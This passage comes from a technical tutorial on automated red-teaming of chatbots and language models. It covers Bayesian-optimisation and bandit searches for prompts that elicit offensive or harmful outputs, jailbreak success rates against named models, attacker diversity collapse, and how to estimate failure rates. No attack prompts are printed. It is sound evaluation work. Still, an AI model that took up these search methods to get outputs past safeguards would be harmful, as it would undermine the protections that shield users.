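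As an example with a single past query, suppose $m = -0.5$ and $s_0 = 0.4$, so an untried prompt has about an 11% chance of scoring above zero. The tester queries one prompt and it fails with a score of 0.3, which is 0.8 above the mean. For another prompt whose correlation with it is 0.8, the predicted mean rises by $0.8 \times 0.8$ to 0.14, and the standard deviation falls to $0.4\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.24$. Its chance of failing is now about 72%. For a prompt with a correlation of only 0.1, the predicted mean rises to −0.42 and the standard deviation stays at almost 0.4, which gives it a 15% chance. The failure therefore directs the search towards similar prompts and leaves the predictions for the rest of the pool nearly as uncertain as before.

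To turn the prediction for $f$ into one for the full objective $L$, the tester subtracts $\lambda g(x)$ from the predicted mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, because $g$ is known exactly.

Frazier describes Bayesian optimization as best suited to fewer than 20 dimensions, with a few hundred evaluations. Sentence embeddings have far more dimensions than that, and Lee and colleagues made thousands of queries. Part of the explanation is probably that the search only has to rank a fixed list of prompts, rather than find the best point in a space of several hundred dimensions.

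### Choosing the next query

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new result will exceed some reference value, counting a result below the reference as zero. The reference is usually the best value so far, but *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) defines the rule for any target. Lee and colleagues use

$$L^+ = \max_i \big[\min(f(x_i), 0) - \lambda\, g(x_i)\big],$$

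where the maximum is over the prompts already queried. (The pseudocode in their appendix has a plus sign before $\lambda$, but the minus sign in the main text is the one that matches the objective.)

Unlike ordinary expected improvement, this rule uses $\min(f(x_i), 0)$, which caps every past score at the failure threshold of 0. Suppose an early query produces an output that scores 0.9. Ordinary expected improvement would then favor only prompts that might beat 0.9, and a prompt almost certain to score 0.5 would have a value of about 0. With the cap, that prompt has a value of about 0.5, before any penalty for similarity. The search can therefore keep collecting failures after it has found a severe one. Until the first failure, the cap has no effect, and the rule favors prompts that might beat the highest score so far.

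Because the predictions are normal, expected improvement has an exact formula. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the standard version, and with the penalty and the new reference it becomes

$$\text{EI}(x) = d\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) + s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad d = \mu(x) - \lambda g(x) - L^+,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the prediction for $x$.

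We can now compare two prompts, with the reference at 0 and no penalty for either. Prompt A has a predicted score of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and prompt B has a predicted score of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

$$\text{EI}(A) = -0.20 \times 0.252 + 0.30 \times 0.319 \approx 0.045$$
$$\text{EI}(B) = -0.05 \times 0.159 + 0.05 \times 0.242 \approx 0.004$$

The tester queries A, even though its predicted score is lower. The prediction for B is so precise that B could exceed the threshold only slightly, while A might exceed it by a wide margin. But if A resembled earlier failures closely enough to lose a further 0.40, its expected improvement would fall to about 0.003, and B would be the better query.

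A is also more likely to fail (25% against 16%), but the prompt more likely to fail does not always have the higher expected improvement. A prompt with a predicted score of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an 84% chance of failing and an expected improvement of about 0.054. One with −0.10 and 0.40 has only a 40% chance of failing, but an expected improvement of 0.115. A tester who cared only about the number of failures would use the last query on the 84% prompt. Expected improvement also depends on severity and uncertainty, so it is only an approximate rule for the stated objective. Other ways to balance exploring against exploiting include bandit methods, which divide the queries among groups of prompts according to the results from each group so far.

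After each batch, the program multiplies the weight $\lambda$ by 1.01 if the similarity among the failures exceeds the limit $D$, and divides it by 1.01 if the similarity is more than one point below $D$. Doubling $\lambda$ takes about 70 batches, which a run of 20,000 queries easily allows. A tester with 500 queries would send only 45 batches after the random start, so $\lambda$ could rise by no more than about 56%. A tester with few queries therefore needs a good starting value or larger steps.

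### Keeping the calculation affordable

Fitting a Gaussian process to $n$ results involves inverting an $n \times n$ matrix. The time for this grows as $n^3$, so twenty thousand results would take 8,000 times as long as one thousand. Lee and colleagues reused two remedies from an earlier attack on text classifiers, described in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022).

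One option is to fit the surrogate to a subset of at most 1,000 results. The program starts with a random tested prompt and repeatedly adds the prompt least similar to its nearest neighbour in the subset. This spreads the subset widely and leaves out near-duplicates. However, the surrogate loses some detail in regions where the search has already made many queries, which are often the regions with the most failures.

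The other is to send ten prompts before refitting. Because the ten with the highest expected improvement might be near-copies whose results mostly repeat the same information, the program keeps the 200 best-rated prompts and puts the best one in the batch. It then repeatedly adds whichever prompt gives the batch's posterior covariance matrix the largest determinant. For two prompts with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$, the determinant is $s^4(1 - \rho^2)$, which is zero if they are perfectly correlated and largest if they are independent. The method therefore promotes variety of meaning within a batch and variety of wording across the failures found.

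With these shortcuts, a 20,000-query search over a pool of 116,000 prompts took three hours on one graphics processor. A tester with only 500 queries can fit the surrogate to every result and has little reason to use batches unless the target model is slow.

### Editing prompts as well as choosing them

A pool search can find only the failures that its pool contains. In a second variant, the program may also change a few words of a prompt before sending it. There are far too many possible edits to rate them all, so the variant uses two surrogates. The first predicts the highest score that any lightly edited version of a pool prompt would get, and the program uses it to choose which prompts to edit. The second predicts the score of a particular edited version, and the program uses it to choose the edit. Only the chosen version goes to the target model, so each edited prompt uses one query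 and the rejected edits take only computing time. With editing, the run on the pool of 116,000 prompts took 13 hours instead of three.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with about three billion parameters, and five pools of prompts. Each method used 20,000 queries, and the results for random choice and both searches are averaged over three runs. "Ranking" means scoring every prompt in the pool for its own offensiveness and sending the 20,000 most offensive. The table gives the hit rate, with Self-BLEU in brackets.

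| Pool and size | Random choice | Ranking | Pool search | Search with editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions written by Bloom, 1 million | 0.8% (51.6) | 7.8% (51.9) | 10.3% (50.8) | 39.1% (48.6) |
| Questions written by OPT-66B, 500,000 | 4.2% (47.3) | 41.5% (52.2) | 11.4% (44.3) | 70.8% (46.4) |
| ConvAI2 dialogues, 116,000 | 1.1% (34.6) | 4.8% (34.4) | 4.3% (33.7) | 44.0% (33.8) |
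| Empathetic Dialogues, 63,000 | 2.8% (38.4) | 6.5% (37.6) | 7.0% (37.7) | 41.3% (35.6) |
| BAD dialogues, 63,000 | 25.2% (42.1) | 57.2% (40.6) | 50.2% (40.7) | 65.2% (39.8) |

On the largest pool, pool search found about 13 times as many failures as random choice, and editing found almost 50 times as many, without making the failures more alike. This increase matters more than the slightly lower similarity scores, because Lee and colleagues set the limit $D$ for pool search 0.1 points below the score that random choice had reached, so the search was already aiming for a lower score.

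The gains were smallest on ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues, mainly because those pools hold few failing prompts. On ConvAI2, 1.1% of randomly chosen prompts produced failures, which suggests that the whole pool holds about 1,300 failing prompts. If so, even a perfect search could reach a hit rate of only about 6.4% in 20,000 queries. Pool search found about 860 failures on ConvAI2, roughly two thirds of the likely total, and about four fifths of the likely total on Empathetic Dialogues. On the Bloom pool it found only about a quarter, despite a much larger gain over random choice. Editing prompts can produce failures beyond those in the pool, and on ConvAI2 it produced about 8,800, several times as many as the pool seems to contain.

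The result on the OPT-66B pool is harder to explain. Plain ranking, which doesn't learn from the results, found more than three times as many failures as pool search. The limit on similarity doesn't explain this, because the similarity of the failures was well below it. The pool is not the whole explanation either, because pool search reached 40.8% on the same pool with GODEL-large, another chatbot.

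Lee and colleagues also tried giving the surrogate the prompt's own offensiveness score alongside its embedding, which raised the hit rate on the OPT-66B pool from 11.4% to 52.5%. With both inputs, the method did at least as well as ranking on all the chatbots and GPT-3. Adding the score requires one classifier call for each prompt in the pool but no extra queries to the target model, so it is an easy improvement when the classifier takes little compute.

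Ranking alone is less reliable. With GPT-3, it found toxic continuations in 24.0% of 10,000 queries, compared with 34.1% for random choice and 50.6% for pool search. But on Marv, a sarcastic chatbot based on GPT-3.5, ranking reached 85.4% in 5,000 queries, more than pool search (76.3%) or editing (82.8%). Ranking is worth trying before building anything more complicated.

Two further baselines used a language model to write new prompts, one by showing it high-scoring prompts from the pool and the other by training it on failing ones. Both needed the target model's output for every prompt in the pool, which for the Bloom pool meant a million queries on top of the budget of 20,000. Despite this extra access, the trained generator reached only 12.0% on that pool, with a Self-BLEU of 58.9, while editing reached 39.1%, with a Self-BLEU of 48.6.

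In another test, Lee and colleagues removed every prompt that their classifier labelled offensive and required edited prompts to be inoffensive as well. Offensive replies to ordinary questions are more worrying, and an offensive prompt could have inflated the judge's score. They used the versions of both searches that also use the prompt's own score. On the Bloom pool, random choice reached 0.6%, pool search 6.4% and editing 15.6%. On ConvAI2, pool search only equalled ranking, at 3.4%, while editing reached 21.2%. Without the restriction, the same version of editing had reached 41.2% and 45.0%, so much of its success had depended on offensive prompts. In a sample from ConvAI2, human raters agreed with only 58.5% of the judge's flagged failures from editing.

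Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, ran a related pool search on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model. They counted a wrong answer to a test question as a failure. Their rule selects prompts that are likely enough to fail and queries the one with the most uncertain prediction. With 100 queries, the hit rate was 48.0% on general reasoning questions, compared with 17.3% for random choice, and 30.0% on school mathematics, compared with 7.0%. The failures were less varied, with a diversity score of about 0.7 compared with 1.0 for random choice. The surrogate was also trained on other models' results before the search, which may explain the high hit rates with so few queries. Huang and colleagues use a separate rule to estimate the average score.

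### Where the search can go wrong

The pool has the largest influence. On BlenderBot-3B, the hit rate of random choice ranged from 0.8% to 25.2% depending only on the pool. If a pool has few failures left, the hit rate falls late in the run, and the tester should extend the pool or allow edits. Missing kinds of prompt are harder to notice, because a search can have a high hit rate on the kinds that are present. The tester can check for gaps by taking failures known from elsewhere, such as user complaints, and looking for similar prompts in the pool. If there are none, the search had little chance of finding those failures.

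The embeddings must place prompts that fail for the same reason near one another. An embedding that mostly captures topic will help little if failures depend on phrasing. The tester can check this without running extra tests by comparing the surrogate's predictions for each batch with the scores that come back. If they are unrelated, the surrogate is not learning, and the hit rate will stay close to what random selection would achieve.

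The benefit of better embeddings is less clear. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) reports better results on 19 chemistry problems with embeddings that adapted together with the Gaussian process than with fixed ones. But in the searches by Huang and colleagues, tuned embeddings gave slightly lower hit rates than untuned ones (46% against 48%, and 28% against 30%).

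There is no agreed size for the random start either. *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) warns that too few initial points give a bad model and too many leave little budget for the search. *Revisiting Bayesian Optimization in the light of the COCO benchmark* (2021) found that small starts did no harm and sped up early progress, but only in problems with up to ten dimensions. *BOCoDe* (2026), a set of engineering benchmarks, uses one initial point per dimension by default and found that the best number varies from problem to problem. Sentence embeddings have several hundred dimensions, so that default would require several hundred random queries, but Lee and colleagues used 50.

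In the example pool, a random start of 50 queries would use a tenth of the budget and miss all 160 failures in the cluster about 45% of the time. A start of 150 lowers that chance to about 9% but uses 30% of the budget. When the start is too small, runs often find quite different failures depending on which random prompts came first. If it is too large, the hit rate stays at the random level for much of the run and is still climbing when the budget ends.

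## Deciding which failures the search should reward

Active search gives every failure the same credit, but a tester may value a severe failure more than a mild one, or a new kind of failure more than the fiftieth example of a known kind. A developer who plans to repair the model may care most about how much each repair will help users. The same searches can rank in opposite orders under different definitions of a good find, so the tester has to choose a definition before starting.

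### Counting failures

The simplest goal is to find as many failures as possible. If prompts fall into a few categories, such as topics or styles of attack, the tester can learn which categories produce failures most often and query those, without predicting the score of every prompt. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after slot machines with different, unknown odds. Each category is an "arm", and each failure is a win. The tester has to divide the budget between categories that have often produced failures so far and categories with too few results to judge.

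*Thompson sampling* does this with the beta distributions used earlier for single prompts. Every category starts with a Beta(1,1) distribution for its failure rate. Before each query, the program draws a random value from each category's distribution and queries the category with the highest value. It then uses the result to update that category's distribution by the rule given earlier.

Suppose category A has produced three failures in four queries, which gives Beta(4,2), and the tester has not yet tried category B. B's random value has a one-in-three chance of being higher than A's, which would give B the next query. If four queries to B all passed, B would have Beta(1,5), and its chance of getting the next query would fall to about 2%. The tester doesn't have to decide how much to explore, because a category with few results has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high value.

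Two other rules are common. *Epsilon-greedy* picks the category with the best record, except for a fixed share of queries (epsilon) that go to random categories. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) picks the category with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the category's hit rate so far, $n_i$ is the number of queries it has received and $n$ is the total number of queries. The second term is a bonus for lack of data, and $c$ sets its size.

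*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared these three rules with simple rotation. The arms were seven multi-turn attack strategies. Every run began with 200 conversations that used the strategies in rotation, and the rule then chose the strategy for 200 more. The table gives the number of successful attacks in the second 200.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro | Uses of the most-used strategy (Llama) |
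| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 156 | 58 | 160 | 29 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 170 | 114 | 170 | 147 |
| UCB | 168 | 131 | 175 | 57 |
| Thompson sampling | 168 | 141 | 174 | 121 |

On Claude, epsilon-greedy had about twice as many successes as rotation, and Thompson sampling had 2.4 times as many. The gains on the other two models were small, because rotation already succeeded about four times in five. On Llama, the adaptive rules' success counts were too close to rank, because chance could easily change any of them by five in a repeat run.

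Horal and colleagues chose UCB for their attack strategies, partly because it kept using all of them. Thompson sampling never tried two of the seven in its 200 conversations with Llama. UCB spread its choices because the team had set $c$ to 2, which makes the bonus large. For a strategy used 28 times out of 200, the bonus is 0.87, more than the difference in success rate between the best and worst strategies. The team also used a second bandit to choose among ten categories of harm. There, UCB spread its choices so evenly that it barely beat rotation (85% against 84%), so they used epsilon-greedy instead (87.5%). With more arms and the same budget, a tester can explore each arm less.

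*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used ten attack styles as arms and tried epsilon-greedy and UCB, but not Thompson sampling. It allowed ten or twenty attempts per harmful request and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. With UCB, it succeeded on 92% of requests to GPT-4o-mini within ten attempts, compared with 24% with one. Repetition could account for nearly all of that increase, since ten independent attempts with a 24% chance each would succeed at least once 94% of the time.

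A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per request, is a better test of the bandit itself. Attackers trained for each style succeeded on 55.8% of requests when the program picked styles at random and on 58.7% when it used epsilon-greedy, a difference of about three of the 104 test requests. The bandit helped untrained attackers more, raising their success rate from 38.5% to 50.9%. The judge in this comparison only checked for refusal phrases, so some of the responses counted as successes may have been harmless.

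Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose which styles a model is weakest against. The two rules often led to different diagnoses. On GPT-3.5-turbo, epsilon-greedy used one style in 71% of its attempts, while UCB used it in only 10%. A rule may settle on a style early partly by luck, so a tester who wants a diagnosis should try every style a fair number of times.

These experiments had no more than ten arms. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined one of about 50,000 harmful requests with one of about 13,000 tactics. This gives more than 600 million arms, too many to learn a separate beta distribution for each. They used a neural version of Thompson sampling, in which a small network predicts success from the embeddings of the request and the tactic. For each of 500 random combinations,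 the program draws a value from a normal distribution around the prediction, then uses the combination with the highest value.

One setting controls how widely these values vary. Zymet and colleagues call the version with wide variation "subtle", because it explores more, and the version with narrow variation "aggressive", because it stays closer to what has worked. They compared both versions with random combination over 10,000 attempts. The table gives the number of successes, with the number of distinct harmful requests among them in brackets.

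| Target model | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

The aggressive version had the most successes on every model, but the subtle version succeeded with the largest number of different requests. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version used each successful request more than four times on average, and its attacks were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.35 against 0.27 for the subtle version. A tester who counts failures would rate the aggressive search nearly three times as good, but one who counts the different requests that the model can be made to answer would prefer the subtle search.

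### Maximizing severity

A tester who cares most about severe failures can maximize the judge's score instead of the number of failures, but the search may then cover only a narrow range of prompts. According to *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), an attacker model trained to maximize the expected toxicity score tends to generate a single high-scoring prompt repeatedly.

Suppose three kinds of prompt produce outputs with average scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker trained to maximize its average score does best by sending only the first kind, because adding either of the others would lower the average from 0.8, even though they also produce bad outputs. *Stable-GFlowNet* instead trains the attacker to generate prompts with probability proportional to their scores. In this example, it would send 42% of the first kind, 32% of the second and 26% of the third. The average score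 would fall to 0.66, but the tester would see all three kinds.

A search over a pool never sends the same prompt twice, but it can send many near-copies. Once a prompt gets a high score, the surrogate predicts high scores for similar prompts. In the example pool, if the failures in the cluster had the highest scores, a search that rewards severity could use all 500 queries there and find none of the other 40 failures. Lee and colleagues reduced the influence of extreme scores by capping past scores at the failure threshold.

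The judge's score may also be a poor measure of harm. An offensiveness classifier could give a crude insult a higher score than calm but dangerous medical advice. A search for the highest scores also tends to collect outputs that the judge overrates. A tester looking for severe failures needs a scale that reflects actual consequences, and people should check the highest-scoring failures.

Replacing the score with a pass/fail reward does not prevent the narrowing. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model rewarded only for success, while retraining the target model to resist it. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours and calculated the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same behaviour. After 24 training updates, this distance fell to between 61% and 63%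 of its starting value in all three runs. Over the same period, the attacker's success rate against the original target model rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value before it fell, so an early check would have missed the decline. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that retraining the target model delays the narrowing, but attackers end up about equally narrow with or without it. Pool searches may narrow less than trained attackers because they have to keep choosing new prompts. Still, neither a count of failures nor a severity score rewards a tester for finding a different kind of failure.

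### Giving less credit for repeats

Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, build that credit into the utility. They divide the positives into types and let each new find of a type add less than the one before. If $m_c$ is the number of finds of type $c$, their main utility is

$$u(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_c \log(1 + m_c),$$

with natural logarithms. Suppose failures come in three types. Nine finds of one type score $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, while three finds of each type score $3 \log 4 \approx 4.2$. A tester who counted failures would rate the two results equally.

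For the last query, the best choice is the prompt with the highest expected gain,

$$\sum_c \Pr(\text{type } c \mid x, \mathcal{D})\,\big[\log(2 + m_c) - \log(1 + m_c)\big].$$

After the search has found nine failures of one type, a tenth would add about 0.095 to the utility, while the first failure of a new type would add 0.693. A prompt with a 12% chance of revealing a new type is therefore slightly better than one with an 80% chance of repeating the familiar type. For earlier queries, Nguyen and Garnett adapted ENS, the lookahead method described above, to the new utility. They also proved that the worst-case limits on fast search methods still apply.

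They tested the method by searching the database for nine kinds of active compound, which together made up about 2% of it, and by searching the citation network for papers from nine conferences and journals, which made up about 31% of the network. Each search had 500 queries, and the table gives averages over 20 runs.

| What the search maximized | Compounds found | Log utility | Papers found | Log utility |
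| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of finds | 415 | 13.8 | 459 | 32.5 |
| Sum of square roots | 304 | 21.1 | 448 | 34.7 |
| Sum of logarithms | 269 | 23.4 | 434 | 34.5 |

The logarithmic search found about a third fewer compounds than the ordinary search, but they were spread much more evenly over the nine kinds. The ordinary search's 415 compounds would have scored about 35 if they had been spread evenly, so their score of 13.8 means that most came from a few kinds. Papers were much easier to find, and the logarithmic search found only about 5% fewer of them. The square root is a compromise, since it reduces the credit for repeats more slowly than the logarithm.

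Rewarding variety can reduce the number of failures found when most of a pool contains few failures. In the example pool, suppose a tester knows that 32% of the prompts in the cluster fail and about 0.4% of the others, and treats each of the 40 scattered failures as its own type. Under the logarithmic utility, this tester should leave the cluster after about 109 finds, which takes about 340 queries. The remaining 160 queries would find 0.7 failures on average outside the cluster, compared with about 50 if the tester stayed. Whether leaving is sensible depends on how much the tester values a first example of a new type of failure.

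The result also depends on what counts as a type of failure. A tester can group failures by wording, topic, attack strategy or cause, and a search may add variety by one of these measures while repeating itself by another. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, found that trained attackers could earn a reward for variety by rewording a few strategies. The attackers' coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving during training. The paper proposes keeping an updated record of the strategies already used and rewarding the attacker for finding others.

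*CoFiBreak* (2026) points out a related weakness of comparing embeddings. Two attacks can look far apart because they ask for different harmful things, even if they use the same strategy. Tava avoided this by comparing only attacks on the same behaviour. *CoFiBreak* instead rewards an attacker for covering more strategies from a fixed list and for variety that does not depend on the harmful request. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful detailed strategies as the best competing method.

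A search that uses a fixed list of failure types gets no credit for finding a type that isn't on it. Nguyen and Garnett similarly assume that the tester knows the number of types in advance and that every item belongs to exactly one. Rewarding variety can also make training unstable. In one setup in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a variety term slightly lowered success on familiar tasks and raised it on unfamiliar ones, but in another it made training collapse.

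If the aim is to repair the model, the most useful way to group failures is by cause. Failures are of the same type if the same change would remove them all, and a second example of a type matters only if it helps the developer make that change.

### What remains after repair

A developer who repairs the failures a search finds can judge the search by how often the repaired model still fails in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues proposed this measure for ordinary software in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability* (1997) and developed it in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998). They compare debug testing (looking for faults) with operational testing (imitating real use) when the developer repairs every failure found.

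Their model divides the failing inputs into *failure regions*, each a set of inputs that one change to the program repairs. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a user's input falls in region $i$, and let $d_i$ be the probability that a debug test does. They assume that regions do not overlap, that the tester notices every failure, and that each repair removes a whole region without causing new failures.

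Region $i$ survives $T$ debug tests with probability $(1 - d_i)^T$. If it survives, it still adds $q_i$ to the failure rate in use. The expected failure rate after testing and repair is therefore

$$\text{debug testing: } \sum_i q_i (1 - d_i)^T, \qquad \text{operational testing: } \sum_i q_i (1 - q_i)^T.$$

With only one region, debug testing is better whenever the tester hits the fault more often than users do ($d > q$). But with several regions, a tester can find failures far more often than users would and still deliver a worse product.

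Frankl and colleagues describe a case with two failure regions. Suppose users hit the common one 1% of the time and the rare one 0.01% of the time. A debug tester runs 50 tests in the part of the input space that contains the rare region, where 20% of tests fail, and 50 in the part that contains the common region, where 1% fail. This tester is almost certain to find a failure but will probably miss the common region, and the expected failure rate after repair is 0.61%. An operational tester with 100 tests has only about a 64% chance of finding any failure, but the expected failure rate after repair is 0.38%. In the worst case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testing keeps finding failures but the repairs do users almost no good.

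They also give an example in which debug testing leaves a lower expected failure rate even though it is less likely to find any failures. A program has 20 failure regions, each in its own part of the input space. Users hit one region 0.1% of the time and each of the others 0.01% of the time. The debug tester divides 400 tests equally among the parts. Each test in the common region's part has a 5% chance of hitting that region, while tests in the other parts almost never hit theirs. Operational testing is more likely to find at least one failure (69% against 64%), but debug testing leaves a lower expected failure rate (0.226% against 0.250%) because the failure it finds is usually the one users hit most.

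Frankl and colleagues admit that this second example took careful adjustment and that the advantage is small. It disappears at about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 tests operational testing leaves 0.07%, compared with 0.19% for debug testing, which still hasn't found the smaller regions. Debug testing has a clearer advantage with very rare faults. If users hit a fault once in a million inputs and a debug tester hits it once in a hundred, the debug tester has a 99% chance of finding it in 500 tests, while an operational tester has a 0.05% chance.

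The search should favour faults that are common in use. Frankl and colleagues show this by comparing methods with the same total of detection rates, $\sum_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the detection rate for failure region $i$. Among these methods, it never helps to make one region easier to find than another that users hit more often. If the tester can run only one test, the best plan is to concentrate entirely on the most common region. With more tests, the best plan gives rarer regions a larger share of the total.

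Averages can hide how unreliable a method is. In another of their examples, users hit one failure region 1% of the time and five others 0.1% of the time each, and the developer wants to lower the total from 1.5% to 1% or less with six tests. A debug tester with good intuition about the small regions runs one test for each region, with an even chance of hitting each small one. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for operational testing, but meets the target only 4% of the time, compared with 6%. Meeting the target requires finding either the large region or all five small ones, and the debug tester has only one chance at the large region, while the operational tester has six.

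Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, argue that developers should look at the whole range of results a testing method might deliver. In their hypothetical example, one method leaves a program with an average failure rate of 1.0%, but a 4% chance that the rate exceeds 2.5%. The other leaves a higher average rate, 1.5%, but a less than 0.1% chance of exceeding 2.5%. A developer whose program must stay at or below 2.5% should prefer the second method.

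### Repairing the example pool

The budget of 500 queries is just enough to test every prompt in the example pool's cluster. Suppose the search finds all 160 failures in the cluster, a hit rate of 32%, and the developer then repairs them all. How much this helps users depends on how often they send prompts from the cluster. The table assumes that users are equally likely to send any prompt within the cluster, and likewise any prompt outside it.

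| Share of use in the cluster | Failure rate before repair | Failure rate after repair | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.453% | 0.421% | 7% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 0.34% | 95% |

In the top row, the cluster contributes only $0.001 \times 0.32 = 0.032\%$ to the failure rate in use. The 40 failures elsewhere contribute $0.999 \times 40/9{,}500 = 0.421\%$, and the search misses them all. It finds four fifths of the failing prompts in the pool, but fixing those lowers the failure rate in use by only a fourteenth.

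An operational tester facing the same pattern of use would find about two failures in 500 queries. If one repair removes the whole cluster and each scattered failure needs its own repair, the expected failure rate after these repairs is 0.426%. The search finds about 70 times as many failures, but the two methods help users almost equally.

The assumption of perfect repairs is less realistic for language models than for ordinary programs. Developers often repair a model by training it on examples, which may fix only the wordings they used or make the model refuse harmless requests. In Tava's experiment, the retrained target models refused harmless requests more often in two runs, by 3.6 and 1.8 percentage points, and equally often in the third. A developer can check how broadly a repair works by leaving some known failures out of training. If a repair based on 120 failures from the cluster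 does not fix the other 40, the cluster was not a single failure region for that repair, and finding more examples from it was more useful than the assumption of perfect repairs implies.

### When ordinary use is the wrong measure

Frankl and colleagues measure the importance of a fault only by how often it causes a failure, though they acknowledge that the consequences of failures can vary greatly. A rare failure that helps someone make a weapon could matter more than thousands of rude replies. The tester can allow for this by multiplying each $q_i$ in the formula by $h_i$, the average harm done by a failure in that region. A good search should then favour regions where $q_i h_i$ is large.

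In the top row of the table, the cluster would account for half of the expected harm if a failure in it were about 13 times as harmful as one elsewhere. If it were 100 times as harmful, the cluster would account for 88%, and the search that lowered the failure rate by only 7% would have been an excellent choice. But estimates of harm are often rough, and a tenfold error in $h_i$ can reverse the decision.

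Attackers are another reason not to rely on ordinary traffic, because they look for prompts that produce harmful output and reuse them. An attacker who discovers the cluster can send only prompts from it and succeed 32% of the time, even if ordinary users send such prompts once in a thousand. An attacker who keeps a list of the prompts that caused failures will succeed every time. Fixing the model's failures across the cluster stops both attackers.

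For this threat, the $q_i$ in the formula should describe what attackers send, which is harder to learn than what users send. Past attacks are some guide, but attackers change their methods when a repair blocks the old ones. A fault that nobody exploits today can become the one attackers use most once the developer repairs the others, so searching for varied failures is more useful against attackers than one would expect from traffic figures alone.

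## Estimating a failure rate with a stated margin of error

A developer who wants to know whether a repair worked, or whether a model is fit for release, needs a failure rate rather than a list of failures. That rate is hard to interpret until the tester has defined the *estimand*, the exact quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate.

### Choosing the estimand

The tester has to decide which prompts to include and how much weight to give each one. In the example pool, drawing every prompt with equal probability estimates the pool's 2% failure rate. Drawing prompts in proportion to how often users send them estimates the failure rate in actual use, which was 6.7% when a fifth of the prompts users sent came from the cluster.

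The failure rate in a pool of prompts may also differ from the rate in the population the prompts came from. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, treats the two rates separately and gives each its own error allowance. If the 10,000 prompts were a random sample of user traffic, running all of them would still leave a margin of about 0.3 points around the 2% failure rate. The worst-case bound in *CELEUS* would give a margin of about 1.5 points for a pool of this size, if half of a 5% error allowance were assigned to that bound. If someone wrote the prompts by hand, no formula relates the pool's failure rate to the rate in actual use.

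The tester must also choose between counting responses and counting prompts. Suppose every prompt in a set has a 20% chance of failing on each run. The failure rate per response is 20%, but about 67% of the prompts will fail at least once in five runs. Both numbers are correct, and calling either one "the failure rate" will mislead some readers. A tester may also want the failure probability of a single prompt. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sampling responses to one prompt until there is enough evidence to tell whether that probability is above or below a chosen limit.

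Running new prompts gives more information about a failure rate over many prompts than repeating the same ones. In the example pool, where a prompt always gives the same result, running 100 prompts five times each produces 500 outputs but no more information than running each prompt once. A tester who treats the outputs as 500 independent results will report a margin of 1.2 percentage points when the actual margin is about 2.7. If outputs vary from run to run, repeat runs add some information, but running 500 prompts once each is still at least as precise on average.

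### A random sample of fixed size

If a tester sends 500 randomly chosen prompts from the example pool, about 10 will fail. The estimate is then 2%, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{500}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% describes the procedure: if many testers each drew their own sample, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. No surrogate model is involved, so no surrogate can be wrong.

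Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries $n$, halving it takes four times as many queries. The increase is smaller when the pool of prompts is small, since the tester eventually runs out of untested prompts.

| Margin at a 2% failure rate | Queries, very large population | Queries, pool of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 750 | 700 |
| 0.5 points | 3,000 | 2,300 |
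| 0.25 points | 12,000 | 5,500 |
| 0.1 points | 75,000 | 8,800 |

When failures are rare, the margin of error is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ times the estimated failure rate, where $k$ is the number of failures in the sample. Ten failures give a margin of plus or minus 62% of the estimate, and 100 failures give plus or minus 20%. If a model fails once in a thousand prompts, finding 100 failures by random sampling takes about 100,000 queries.

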